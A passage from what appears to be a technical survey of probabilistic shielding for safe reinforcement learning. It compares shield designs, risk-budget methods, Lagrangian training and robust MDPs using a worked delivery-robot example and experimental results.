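The shield allows a choice other than the safest ones only if this total is at least the maximum risk of the initial state minus λ. For the robot, the total must be at least 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Proposing the short route adds nothing, so the shield blocks it. Proposing a fair coin toss adds only 1/2 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.05, so the shield blocks that too, even though a robot that used the coin toss after both lights would meet the threshold exactly.

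In the four-step example, the agent can earn some freedom by being careful. The maximum risk at the start is 0.3439, so the agent needs an incurred safety of 0.2439:

| Careful step | Maximum risk before | Maximum risk after | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3439 | 0.2710 | 0.0729 |
| 2 | 0.2710 | 0.1900 | 0.1539 |
| 3 | 0.1900 | 0.1000 | 0.2439 |

The pessimistic shield therefore allows a risky step only at the end. If the agent never randomises, the optimistic shield allows one risky step at any time and blocks a second, which would raise the incurred risk to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The optimistic shield is safe for such an agent in this example because every branch off the agent's current path is a crash, after which the agent has no more choices to make.

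An agent that tosses coins can still exceed the threshold. Suppose it uses a fair coin to choose between a careful and a risky first step, then always proposes a risky second step. The incurred risk is 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1 if the first step was careful, and 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.095 if it was risky and the agent survived. The optimistic shield allows the second step in both cases. Even if the agent is careful from then on, its total crash probability is 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.045 = 0.145.

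In general, the optimistic shield is fully permissive, and the pessimistic shield is fully safe. Each also has a weaker form of the other property. Under the optimistic shield, the agent's choices in any one run match those of some safe strategy. The pessimistic shield intervenes only if the agent's choices so far match those of some unsafe strategy. Heck and colleagues compare the optimistic shield to treating the agent as innocent until proven guilty, and the pessimistic shield to treating it as guilty until proven innocent. The step-wise rule with a ratio δ does not guarantee even the weaker properties.

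### Saturated shields

A shield can be less strict than the pessimistic one and still be safe. For example, it could let the robot take the short route after light A but never after light B. No strategy under this shield could have a crash probability above 0.1. Heck and colleagues call the shield saturated because allowing anything more after light B would make it unsafe.

The robot has infinitely many saturated shields. For any p between 0 and 1, a shield can let the robot take the short route with probability up to p after light A and up to 1 − p after light B. The highest crash probability is then

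1/2 × p × 0.2 + 1/2 × (1 − p) × 0.2 = 0.1

With p = 1/2, this shield allows the fair coin toss after both lights but no longer allows "short after A only", which is just as safe. None of these shields is more permissive than all the others, so the designer has to decide which safe strategies matter most. Designers make a similar choice with multi-strategies by assigning penalties.

Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield exists for every MDP and every threshold that some strategy meets. The general proof uses the axiom of choice, so it shows that such a shield exists but gives no algorithm for constructing one. The proof does not need the axiom for MDPs without loops, which have finitely many paths.

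### Building a shield from experience

In practice, a shield only has to be permissive about things the agent actually wants to do. Heck and colleagues start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then use a log of the agent's behaviour to extend it:

1. Take the next history and proposed choice from the log.
2. Suppose that the shield allowed this choice, as well as everything it already allows.
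3. Calculate the highest risk of any strategy that the shield would then let through.
4. If this risk is at most λ, add the choice to the shield. Otherwise, leave the shield as it is.

The calculation in step 3 is like solving the Bellman equation for maximum risk on the tree of logged histories. Where the log has no information, the calculation uses the minimum risk, because the shield will impose the safest actions there.

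If the robot's log begins with "short after light A", the highest risk becomes 0.1 and the shield accepts the choice. It then rejects "short after light B", which would raise the risk to 0.2. If the entries were in the opposite order, the shield would accept "short after light B" and reject "short after light A". An unimportant choice early in the log can therefore cause the shield to reject a more useful one later. For every entry it has processed, however, the shield makes the same decision as some saturated shield.

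This offline method needs a log before the agent starts work. The online method collects the log while the agent works, one episode at a time, where an episode for the robot is one delivery. Suppose the robot sees light B on its first delivery and proposes the short route. The shield makes it take the long route instead, but adds "short after light B" once the delivery is over. From the second delivery on, the robot may take the short route after light B, though never after light A.

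The threshold applies to each episode separately. With λ = 0.1, the online method keeps the crash probability of each delivery at or below 0.1, but a robot that makes many deliveries may still crash eventually.

It may seem wasteful to block a choice on one delivery and allow it on the next. The shield could instead run the check immediately and allow the choice if it passes. But Heck and colleagues prove that this is unsafe, even though every shield it produces is safe. Suppose that the robot always proposes the short route:

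- If it sees light A, the shield checks "short after light A", calculates a highest risk of 0.1 and allows it.
- If it sees light B, the shield checks "short after light B", calculates a highest risk of 0.1 and allows it.

The robot sees only one light per delivery, so the shield never has to check both choices together. Before the delivery, the robot can expect to take the short route whichever light it sees, with a crash probability of 0.2. Updating between deliveries avoids this problem because the shield has fixed what to allow after each light before the robot sees either one.

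Here is what each shield does if the robot always proposes the short route:

| Shield | Does it pass after light A? | Does it pass after light B? | Crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | No | No | 0 |
| Step-wise, with any ratio δ above 0 | No | No | 0 |
| Optimistic | Yes | Yes | 0.2 |
| Pessimistic | No | No | 0 |
| Saturated, with p = 1 | Yes | No | 0.1 |
| Online, after a first delivery past light B | No | Yes | 0.1 |
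| Updated at every step | Yes | Yes | 0.2 |

### How the shields performed

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on four models:

- a slippery corridor with a pit, which has 15 states
- a power management problem with 797 states, in which a device must serve requests before its battery runs out
- a small drone delivery problem with 1,859 states
- a larger drone delivery problem with about 87,000 states

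The experiments used three agents and three thresholds for each model. The greedy agent ignored safety, the timid agent had learned to prefer safe choices, and the random agent chose among all actions with equal probability. In every model, some strategy could avoid all risk. The step-wise rule with a ratio was therefore no more permissive than the classical shield, since any multiple of zero is zero. The more interesting comparison is with an additive version of the rule, which limits how much an action may add to the lowest available risk.

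The additive rule exceeded the threshold in 12 of the 36 combinations. It did worst on power management, where no single action of the greedy agent was dangerous enough to block, although its total risk was 0.479. The table gives the risk for that agent, followed by the share of its choices that each shield allowed:

| Shield | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive step-wise rule | 0.479 (100%) | 0.479 (100%) | 0.479 (100%) |
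| Classical | 0 (77%) | 0 (77%) | 0 (77%) |
| Offline | 0.010 (79%) | 0.050 (85%) | 0.097 (91%) |
| Online | 0.010 (79%) | 0.047 (84%) | 0.062 (87%) |

The online shield kept the risk within all three thresholds and still allowed most of the agent's choices. However, its figures come from simulated episodes of 50 steps, whereas the others come from model checking. In the same kind of simulation, the optimistic shield allowed nearly all of the greedy agent's choices, yet the measured risk was only about 0.165. The simulations therefore seem to understate the risk in this model, so the offline shield's figures are fairer to compare with 0.479.

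The additive rule sometimes did better than the safe shields. With a threshold of λ = 0.2, it allowed 92% of the greedy agent's choices in the larger drone model with a risk of 0.139, while the offline shield allowed 74%. But the designer would have had to check this particular agent to know the result was safe. In the smaller drone model, the greedy agent had a risk of 0.24 under the additive rule, which is above the same threshold.

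The pessimistic shield was barely more permissive than the classical one. The optimistic shield blocked very little and often let agents exceed the threshold. Only the shields built from experience were both safe and noticeably more permissive than the classical shield, but they needed a lot of data. In most cases with λ = 0.2, the offline shield came close to its best performance after 40,000 logged steps. But for the random agent in the smaller drone model, it was no better than the classical shield even after a million steps, probably because an agent that acts at random rarely repeats a history.

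### What does a shield lose without memory?

A shield can learn faster if it decides only by the current state. Heck and colleagues build these memoryless shields in the same way as before, except that once the shield allows a choice in a state, it must allow that choice every time the agent is there. Unlike a multi-strategy, which comes from an optimisation over penalties, such a shield comes from the agent's behaviour.

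At the robot's junction, a memoryless shield cannot allow the short route outright, because the robot could then take it after both lights. The shield can allow the fair coin toss, which has an overall crash probability of 0.1.

The effect on permissiveness varied widely. These are the shares of choices that the two kinds of offline shield allowed with λ = 0.2:

| Model and agent | With full history | Memoryless |
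|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy | 97% | 74% |
| Smaller drone model, greedy | 66% | 24% |
| Larger drone model, greedy | 74% | 16% |
| Power management, greedy | 91% | 92% |
| Smaller drone model, random | 72% | 81% |

In the larger drone model, the memoryless shield was no more permissive than the classical one. In the last two rows, the memoryless shield did better than the full-history shield because it could apply what it had learned to new histories.

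Ignoring the history did not make the shields much faster, but it could save memory. The table gives the range across the four models for the greedy agent with λ = 0.2:

| Shield | Choices checked per second | Extra memory in megabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 2,200–2,900 | 1–11 |
| Optimistic | 1,500–2,400 | 2–10 |
| Pessimistic | 1,700–2,600 | 2–10 |
| Offline, full history | 1,600–2,300 | 40–391 |
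| Online, full history | 700–1,800 | 72–432 |
| Offline, memoryless | 1,200–2,500 | 27–194 |

The optimistic and pessimistic shields depend on the history, but they store only a running total. The shields built from experience store individual choices. They also solve a small linear program for each proposal, because they can safely allow any weighted average of two choices they allow after the same history. The memoryless version reduced memory use from 391 to 27 megabytes for power management, but made little difference for the corridor and the larger drone model.

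Episode length affected the online shield's speed more than model size did. In the smaller drone model, the shield checked about 2,200 choices per second when episodes lasted 10 steps, but only 300 when they lasted 200. Even at the slower rate, a check took less than four milliseconds on average. Heck and colleagues also define a compromise between the two kinds of shield that stores only the last few steps, but they have not yet tested it.

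## Can an agent learn a good strategy while staying within the threshold?

The shields in the previous section filter a strategy the agent already has. In reinforcement learning, the agent develops its strategy by trial and error, gradually favouring the actions that earn the most reward. The goal is to find the strategy with the highest expected reward among those whose probability of ever reaching a bad state is at most λ. The agent should also stay within λ during training, while its strategy is still poor.

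An agent that knew nothing about its surroundings could not stay within the threshold while learning, because it could discover a danger only by encountering it. Most shielding methods therefore assume that the designer knows the probabilities that matter for safety. The delivery robot's designer, for example, might know how often each light appears and that the short route causes a crash with probability 0.2. The robot would still have to learn which route is more punctual and how much punctuality is worth.

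### Giving each state a risk budget

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues add a risk budget q to each state. This is the highest probability of reaching a bad state that the agent may still run from there. The method has five steps:

1. Compute an upper bound u(s) on the minimum risk of every state s, using one of the sound forms of value iteration. The bound for the initial state must be at most λ.
2. Replace each state s with pairs (s, q), where q lies between u(s) and 1. The agent starts with a budget of λ.
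3. In (s, q), the agent chooses a probability σ(a) for each action a. It also declares a budget b(t) for every possible next state t, which must be at least u(t).
4. The shield accepts this choice only if the average next budget is no higher than the current one: Σₐ σ(a) · Σₜ δ(s, a)(t) · b(t) ≤ q.
5. The environment determines the next state t, and the agent continues from (t, b(t)).

The agent always has at least one acceptable choice, which is to take the safest action and give each next state its upper bound. Because u is an inductive upper bound, the risk of this choice is at most u(s).

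The robot leaves the depot with a budget of 0.1. The two lights are equally likely, so their budgets may add up to at most 0.2. The robot keeps its budget as it drives on from the light to the junction. There, a crash has a budget of 1, and the other outcomes need none. Taking the short route with probability x therefore uses 0.2 × x of the budget. The last column below shows the expected reward if an on-time delivery is worth 2 after light A and 1 after light B:

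| Budget after A | Budget after B | Short route after A | Short route after B | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | always | never | 1.0 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | probability 3/4 | probability 1/4 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | probability 1/2 | probability 1/2 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | refused at the depot | refused at the depot | – |

The first three divisions are equally safe, so the robot can try them all during training and learn from the rewards that the first is best. If both lights gave the same reward, all three would be equally good.

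The budget also prevents the agent from taking a small risk repeatedly. In the four-step example from the previous section, each risky step causes a crash with probability 0.1. If an agent with a budget of 0.1 takes a risky first step, the budget b for its remaining steps must satisfy 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × b ≤ 0.1, so b = 0 and all later steps must be careful. With a budget of 0.2, it would have 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.111, left after surviving the first risky step. This is slightly more than 0.1 because the agent needs the remaining budget only in the 90% of runs that survive.

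### What the method guarantees

Under the safety theorem, any strategy that follows the rules above and depends only on the current state and budget reaches a bad state with probability at most λ. The proof uses induction on n to show that the probability of reaching a bad state within n steps is at most the current budget. For n = 0, the probability is 0 from any state that is not bad, so the bound holds. If the bound holds for n steps from every next state, then the probability for n + 1 steps is at most the average next budget, which the shield keeps at or below the current budget. The bound therefore holds for every n, and also in the limit.

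The theorem holds even for a poor strategy, so it applies from the first training episode. But it limits the risk only per episode. An agent that trained for 500 episodes and took the full risk allowed by a threshold of 0.01 in each would have about five accidents on average.

The optimality theorem has three parts:

- The model with budgets has an optimal strategy that is deterministic and memoryless. "Deterministic" here means that the agent always picks the same action probabilities and next budgets in a given state with a given budget.
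- If the bounds u are exact, this strategy earns as much as the best safe strategy in the original model, including strategies that use memory.
- If some strategy has a risk strictly below λ, the best reward available under the shield approaches that optimum as the bounds become more accurate.

The first part makes the problem suitable for ordinary learning algorithms, which usually look for memoryless strategies. When the reward is discounted and the risk is not, the original model may have no optimal strategy that is memoryless, and the budget provides the memory it lacks.

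Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much reward an inaccurate bound can cost. Let e be the largest error in u, and let the total undiscounted reward lie between −B and B. The loss is then at most

2B · e / (e + λ − u(s̄))

Suppose the robot earns 1 for being on time, and both e and u(depot) are 0.001. With λ = 0.1, it loses at most 0.02. With λ = 0.002, the formula gives 1, which is no guarantee. A threshold close to the minimum risk therefore needs very accurate bounds.

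The same paper explains when a simplified safety model can rule out the best strategy. The robot's two lights are equally safe, so a designer might merge them into one state. Both lights would then need the same budget, and the robot could no longer earn 1.0 by taking all its risk at light A. Merging "on time" and "late" would do no harm, because the robot has no choices left by then.

Both optimality results concern the strategies the shield makes available. They do not guarantee that a particular learning algorithm will find the best one.

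### Why declaring budgets avoids the impossibility result

Heck and colleagues proved that no shield can be both safe and fully permissive, but their proof considers only shields whose inputs are the history and the proposed choice. After light A, those inputs are the same for a robot that takes the short route only after light A and one that takes it after both lights.

Budgets let the shield distinguish the two robots at the depot. The first robot can declare a budget of 0.2 after light A and 0 after light B. When it reaches light A, it has already committed to the second budget. The second robot would need 0.2 after both lights, and the shield refuses this before either light appears.

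With exact bounds, any safe strategy can pass the shield unchanged if the agent declares its true risk in each next state. The shield may still restrict an agent that misjudges its own risk. For example, if the agent declares 0.1 after both lights and then always proposes the short route after light A, the shield will allow that route only half the time, although the agent's overall plan may have been safe. The agent must also output budgets, so a designer cannot simply put this shield around a finished agent that produces only actions.

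A simpler option is to fix the allowances in advance. *RECREG* (2026) gives each time step its own risk allowance, with the allowances adding up to at most λ, and relies on a backup strategy that is known to be safe enough from the start. The proof splits the risk at the last step where the agent used its own action. The risk before that step is at most the sum of the earlier allowances, and following the backup strategy afterwards adds at most that step's allowance. However, a fixed schedule can waste much of the permitted risk. The robot chooses its route at its third step, after leaving the depot and driving on from the light. If the allowances were 0.05, 0.025, 0.0125 and so on, only 0.0125 would be available for that choice, and the first two allowances would go unused.

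### What penalties can and cannot promise

The more common approach in constrained learning is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each unsafe event. During training, Lagrangian methods raise the penalty when the agent exceeds the limit and lower it when the agent is below the limit. PPO-Lagrangian applies this method to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that improves a neural network's strategy in small steps.

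For the robot, as before, the best strategy switches from "always short" to "always long" once the penalty exceeds 2. Suppose that in each round of training the robot finds the best strategy for the current penalty. The penalty then changes by three times the difference between the crash probability and 0.1, which is 0.3 up or down:

| Round | Penalty | Best strategy | Crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
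| 1 | 0 | always short | 0.2 |
| 7 | 1.8 | always short | 0.2 |
| 8 | 2.1 | always long | 0 |
| 9 | 1.8 | always short | 0.2 |
| 10 | 2.1 | always long | 0 |

The robot exceeds the threshold in each of the first seven rounds and in every second round after that. From round 8 on, its crash probability averages 0.1, but its final strategy depends on when training stops. Starting with a penalty of 10 would prevent the early violations, but the robot would take the long route for 27 rounds before trying the short one.

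Real algorithms change the strategy gradually, so they may settle near the coin toss instead of jumping back and forth. According to *ProSh*, Lagrangian methods offer good trade-offs between reward and violations, given enough training and tuning, but don't guarantee safety at any particular time.

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) limits how far the strategy can move in each update and uses a local estimate to predict whether the new strategy will stay within the cost limit. This estimate is reliable only near the current strategy. *ProSh* points out that CPO does not formally guarantee that an update is safe, even late in training.

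### How the budget method performed

To use the budget method with a neural network, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues have the agent output a first and a second choice of action, along with the next budgets. If the first choice fits the current budget, the agent takes it. If only the second fits, the shield mixes the two and gives the first the highest probability that the budget allows. For example, if a robot at the junction has a budget of 0.1 and chooses "short, then long", the shield gives each action a probability of 0.5. Mixing two actions is always enough, because the budget adds only one linear constraint to the action probabilities.

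They trained the shielded agent with PPO on these tasks:

| Task | States in the safety model | λ | Longest episode | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 0.001 | 40 | 25,000 |
| Bomb grid, small | 81 | 0.05 | 100 | 25,000 |
| Bomb grid, large | 900 | 0.05 | 250 | 100,000 |
| Bridge crossing, two versions | 400 | 0.01 | 600 | 200,000 |
| Pac-Man, one ghost | over 100,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 500,000 |

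In the media task, the agent keeps a data buffer from running empty and must use the fast refill for no more than half of the steps. In the grid tasks, it must reach a goal without hitting a bomb or falling into lava, and its moves sometimes go in the wrong direction. The Pac-Man safety model omits the coins.

The shielded agent stayed within the threshold throughout training in every task. It reached or nearly reached the maximum reward in all the bomb and bridge tasks. It learned slightly more slowly than plain PPO in most tasks and much more slowly in the bridge tasks. Plain PPO quickly learned to go straight towards the goal, whereas the shielded agent had to discover the bridge or a way around the lava.

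PPO-Lagrangian and CPO seemed to learn the constraint, but neither optimised the reward across all the tasks. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest that such algorithms converge slowly when the safety requirement is very strict, so they ran further tests with a threshold of 0.5. CPO then found the best strategy in the media task and the small bomb grid while staying roughly within the limit, but it needed much more training than the shielded agent. PPO-Lagrangian did not converge in either task. Neither algorithm converged within a million steps in the larger bomb grid or the bridge tasks.

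The comparison favours the shield in that the shielded agent had the safety probabilities from the start, while PPO-Lagrangian and CPO had to learn about the dangers from experience. The results show how much those probabilities help when the designer has them.

### Learning the budgets without a model

*ProSh* removes the need for a safety model. It trains a second neural network, called a cost critic, to estimate the lowest expected future cost after each action. The shield uses these estimates in place of the upper bounds. If the agent's proposal exceeds its budget, the shield mixes in just enough of the action with the lowest estimated cost to meet the budget.

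The guarantee now depends on the accuracy of the critic. If the critic's largest error is Δ and the cost has a discount factor of γ, the expected discounted cost can exceed the budget by up to 2Δ / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.001, the excess can reach 0.2, twice the robot's threshold. Keeping it below 0.01 would require an error below 0.00005 for every state and action. The bound also applies to a discounted cost, which can be much lower than the probability of an accident late in a run.

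ProSh's optimality theorem covers only deterministic environments, where each action has a single possible outcome. In other environments its strategy can be suboptimal, as in the robot example. The agent chooses a total budget for an action, and each next state receives its estimated minimum cost plus the same surplus. Both lights have a minimum cost of 0, so both receive 0.1, ignoring discounting. The robot therefore cannot save its risk for light A, and it earns 0.9 instead of 1.0 in the version with double rewards. The paper suggests, as future work, that an agent could learn where risk is most worthwhile.

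The experiments used six simulated robot tasks with continuous movements, and limited the expected cost of an episode to 5 or 10 rather than limiting a probability. ProSh stayed within the limit throughout in two tasks that involved running at a restricted speed, and after a few steps in two that involved circling inside a boundary. In two tasks that involved reaching a goal past hazards, its average cost was below the limit, but the variation between runs extended above it. CPO violated the limit in all six tasks, though it earned somewhat more reward than ProSh in the goal tasks.

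PPO-Saute was usually the only other safe method. It also adds a budget to the state, but its budget is the cost the current run can still incur. This is too strict for a probability threshold. If a crash has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.1, any run with a crash exceeds the limit, so the robot would always have to take the long route. In the goal tasks, PPO-Saute was safe but earned almost no reward.

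### Making dangerous actions less likely

Other methods also work without a full model but do not enforce a threshold. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) multiplies the agent's probability for each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A small logic program calculates the safety probabilities from sensor readings and rules such as "accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9".

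At the robot's junction, the short route is safe with probability 0.8 and the long route with probability 1. A fair coin toss therefore becomes

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.444

for the short route, which lowers the crash probability from 0.1 to about 0.089. But a robot that always takes the short route is unaffected, because rescaling turns its only option back into a certainty. Its crash probability remains 0.2. Yang and colleagues prove that the new strategy is at least as safe as the old one in every state, according to the logic program, but this does not keep the total risk below any particular λ.

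The reweighting is a smooth calculation, so a learning algorithm can adjust the neural network through it. Yang and colleagues also add a penalty for unsafe strategies during training. In two grid games and a car-racing game, their agent committed about half as many violations as plain PPO and about a quarter fewer than an agent whose shield rejected unsafe actions. Its rewards were similar or slightly higher. In the racing game, the agent with the rejecting shield committed 18% more violations than plain PPO, even with perfect sensors, because the sensors did not capture the car's inertia.

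By default, the logic program considers only the next step. Yang and colleagues tested longer horizons in their version of Pac-Man:

| Steps ahead | Sensors | Size of the compiled program | Evaluation time in seconds | Normalised violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 | not reported |

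Looking further ahead made the agent safer, but the cost grew so quickly that four steps were already impractical.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia et al., 2026) extends the horizon by shielding whole manoeuvres, called options, such as "drive north to the next intersection". An option's safety is the expected product of the safety probabilities of its steps, so an option with three steps that are each safe with probability 0.95 is safe with probability about 0.86. A critic learns these values from experience by treating an option's safety as the safety of its next step multiplied by the safety of the remaining steps. The shield then reweights the agent's probabilities for the options in the same way as for single actions.

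This requires the designer to supply the options, each of which must end within a fixed number of steps. It also assumes that the safety of each step is independent of the others once the route is known. In the experiments, the safety rules were also correct and the sensors had no noise.

Ascari and colleagues tested the method in a simulated city where pedestrians block the shortest route during school hours. On one map, the agent also repeated its previous move with probability 0.3, which imitated inertia. On that map, option shielding reduced violations by 75% compared with one-step logic shielding when the critic learned during training, and by 98% when it had learned beforehand. The reductions were 80% and 99% compared with a Lagrangian method that used the same options. On a larger map, one-step shielding also led to few violations, but its agent never learned to reach the goal.

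The critic estimates risk only up to the end of the current option, and reweighting still leaves some probability on every option that is not certain to be unsafe. An agent that chooses many options in a row can therefore accumulate risk, just as it can under a step-by-step shield.

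## What if the probabilities are unknown or the state is hidden?

Most of the guarantees so far hold only if the probabilities in the model are correct. The delivery robot's coin toss keeps its crash probability at λ = 0.1 because the short route causes a crash with probability 0.2. If the true probability were 0.25, the same coin toss would give a crash probability of 0.125.

Suppose the designer knows only that the figure lies between 0.15 and 0.25. To stay within the threshold in the worst case, the robot may take the short route at most 0.1 / 0.25 = 40% of the time. The results then depend on the true figure:

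| Crash probability of the short route | Overall crash probability | On-time probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.54 |

The on-time probability that the designer can guarantee therefore falls from 0.6 to 0.54.

### Interval and robust MDPs

A robust MDP gives each action a set of possible distributions over next states instead of just one. In an interval MDP, each transition has a lower and an upper bound, and the set contains every distribution within those bounds. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes the model as a game between the agent and an opponent called nature. The agent picks an action, and nature then picks the distribution that is worst for the agent.

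The Bellman equation for minimum risk gains one extra step:

x(s) = min over actions a of max over distributions P in the set for (s, a) of Σₜ P(t) · x(t)

Worst-case value iteration applies this equation repeatedly. For intervals, nature's choice is easy to compute. Suppose an action leads to three states:

| Next state | Risk from there | Interval | Nature's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| crash | 1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.2 |
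| icy road | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.4 |
| clear road | 0 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 |

Nature first gives every state its lower bound, which uses 0.7 of the probability. It then assigns the remaining 0.3, starting with the riskiest state. The crash state gets 0.1, reaching its upper bound, and the icy road gets the other 0.2. The action's worst-case risk is 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.32.

This calculation assumes that the unknown probabilities can vary independently for each state and action, a property known as rectangularity, which can make it too pessimistic. Suppose two short routes run along opposite banks of a river, and any wind that makes one more dangerous makes the other safer. Their crash probabilities are p and 0.4 − p, with p between 0.15 and 0.25. A robot that picks a route by tossing a fair coin crashes with probability 0.2 in any wind, but the worst-case calculation gives 0.25.

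Without the rectangularity assumption, Suilen and colleagues report that, for discounted rewards, even evaluating a given strategy is NP-hard and the best strategy may need both memory and randomness. With rectangular intervals, some deterministic memoryless strategy is optimal, but the natural worst-case version of the linear program for MDPs is no longer linear or even convex.

### From samples to intervals

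Designers who have no intervals can estimate them from trial runs. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, illustrate this with a die that may be biased. If a face does not appear in five throws, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval from 0 to 0.55 for its probability, with an error probability of 0.1.

After n samples, the formula puts the true probability within

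√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the observed frequency, except with probability δ. To learn the short route's crash probability to within 0.05 with δ = 0.05, the designer needs 738 trial runs, of which about 148 would end in a crash. A more precise method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, needs far fewer. After 60 crashes in 300 runs, it gives an interval from about 0.156 to 0.250. Either way, the trials should take place in a simulator.

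A result of this kind is "probably approximately correct" (PAC). It involves two error parameters, which are easy to confuse with the safety threshold λ:

- ε is the largest acceptable distance between the reported value and the true one.
- δ is the largest acceptable probability that the samples were misleading and the result is wrong.

With λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the designer can be 95% confident that the robot's crash probability is at most 0.1. If the samples were misleading, the crash probability may be higher than 0.1 on every delivery, so the error does not average out over many deliveries. Before anyone collects the samples, the overall probability that a given delivery ends in a crash could be as high as 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.145.

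In a larger model, the intervals for all transitions must be correct at the same time, so the designer divides δ among them. With 10,000 transitions, each interval gets an error probability of 0.000005. This raises the number of samples per action only from 738 to about 2,580, but the designer needs that many for every action in every state.

Most algorithms work in rounds: they sample, compute intervals, solve the interval MDP, and repeat if the answer is not precise enough. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) found a mistake in most published versions of this loop, which use the whole of δ again in every round. An interval that is correct 95% of the time at a fixed sample size can be wrong much more often if the program chooses when to stop based on the results.

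One remedy is to give each round a smaller share of δ than the last, such as a half, then a quarter. Kueffner and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, intervals that hold at all sample sizes simultaneously. Their tool needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best.

### Transitions that nobody has seen

Samples alone cannot show that something is impossible. If the robot takes the long route 300 times without a crash, the crash probability there could still be about 0.01. The designer needs extra knowledge, which usually takes one of two forms:

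- The transition graph. The designer knows which transitions are possible, but not how probable they are.
- A minimum probability, p_min. Every transition that is possible has at least this probability.

With p_min = 0.01, the chance of missing a possible transition in 299 attempts is below 0.05. With p_min = 0.001, the same confidence requires 2,995 attempts.

### A shield for a learned model

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues extended their risk-budget shield to robust MDPs. The agent still declares a budget for each possible next state, but the shield now compares the current budget with the worst-case average of the next states' budgets. At the junction, a budget of 0.1 therefore lets the robot take the short route with probability 0.4 instead of 0.5.

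The original shield's guarantees provably carry over to a robust MDP whose set of possible transition probabilities is known. Every strategy the shield allows meets the threshold whichever of those probabilities apply, and the shield causes no loss of reward if its risk bounds are exact.

One way to shield an unknown MDP is to sample every state and action in a simulator, compute Clopper–Pearson intervals for the transition probabilities, and build the shield from the resulting interval MDP. If all the intervals contain the true probabilities, every strategy the shield allows is safe in the real MDP. The safety guarantee therefore has the same confidence as the intervals, and it applies both during and after training.

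The lost reward shrinks as the intervals get narrower, but the proven limit on this loss can be very loose. If the robot earns 1 for being on time and the true crash probability of the short route is 0.2, planning with the interval from 0.15 to 0.25 reduces its reward by 0.6 − 0.56 = 0.04. The general formula gives a limit of 1.2, which is more than the robot could earn. If the learned probabilities were within 0.001 of the true ones, the limit would be about 0.06.

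Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared the robust shield with one that treated the observed frequencies as exact. They tested both on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and Pac-Man, using 10 to 20,000 samples per state and action and a confidence level of 95%. The non-robust shield often earned high rewards, but it frequently violated the threshold with small and moderate samples. The robust shield met the threshold throughout, and as the number of samples grew, its rewards approached those of a shield given the true probabilities. With too few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that the method could not build a shield, for example in a version of Pac-Man with slippery movement.

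The theorems are stronger evidence of safety here than the tests, which had only 15 episodes in each of three runs. In ordinary Pac-Man, where the threshold was 0.05, an agent with a true risk of 0.07 would have about a 38% chance of being caught at most twice in 45 episodes, and would then appear to meet the threshold.

### Updating the shield during training

A robot without a simulator has to collect its samples while it works. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* studies this situation, assuming the designer knows the transition graph. The agent starts with a shield based on no data. Every 1,000 episodes, the program re-estimates the probabilities from all the agent's experience and recomputes the shield.

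A cautious shield blocks actions that the agent has hardly tried, as well as those that the data show to be dangerous. The agent therefore can't collect the data that would show which of the rarely tried actions are harmless. An optimistic shield, which uses the best case within each interval, avoids this problem but lets the agent take actions that may turn out to be dangerous. The paper's default is a cautious shield with an exception: on 5% of steps, the agent picks an action at random from all those available, including those that the shield would block. When the random choices had to respect the shield, the agent failed to discover better routes in two of the five test environments.

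The best time between updates varied. In this table, each cell gives the final strategy's reward, followed by the probability of an unsafe episode:

| Episodes between updates | Avoiding another aircraft | Walking around a predator | Visiting checkpoints near a gravity well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 14.94 (12.9%) | −10.74 (9.7%) | −2.32 (0.0%) |
| 1,000 | 14.89 (8.3%) | 5.27 (4.5%) | 8.27 (3.9%) |
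| 2,000 | 14.72 (7.0%) | 6.06 (4.0%) | 12.92 (8.2%) |

Near the gravity well, an agent without a shield earned a reward of 30.35, but 99.2% of its episodes were unsafe. A shield that used the true probabilities reduced the risk to 4.5% and the reward to 19.86. With the adaptive shield, the agent was about as safe as with the true probabilities but earned less than half as much reward as it did with them.

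In the aircraft task, the cautious shield was less safe than the optimistic one. The agent found a mediocre route early and used it often, so the route's intervals became narrow and its worst case looked good. The shield then kept the agent on that route, although actions the agent had rarely tried may have led to a safer one.

The number of steps the shield looks ahead can also matter a great deal. In one environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. When the shield looked ahead 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the dangerous road and had a 40.1% risk, but when it looked ahead 100 steps, the agent took the safe road.

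### Requirements that no finite sample can settle

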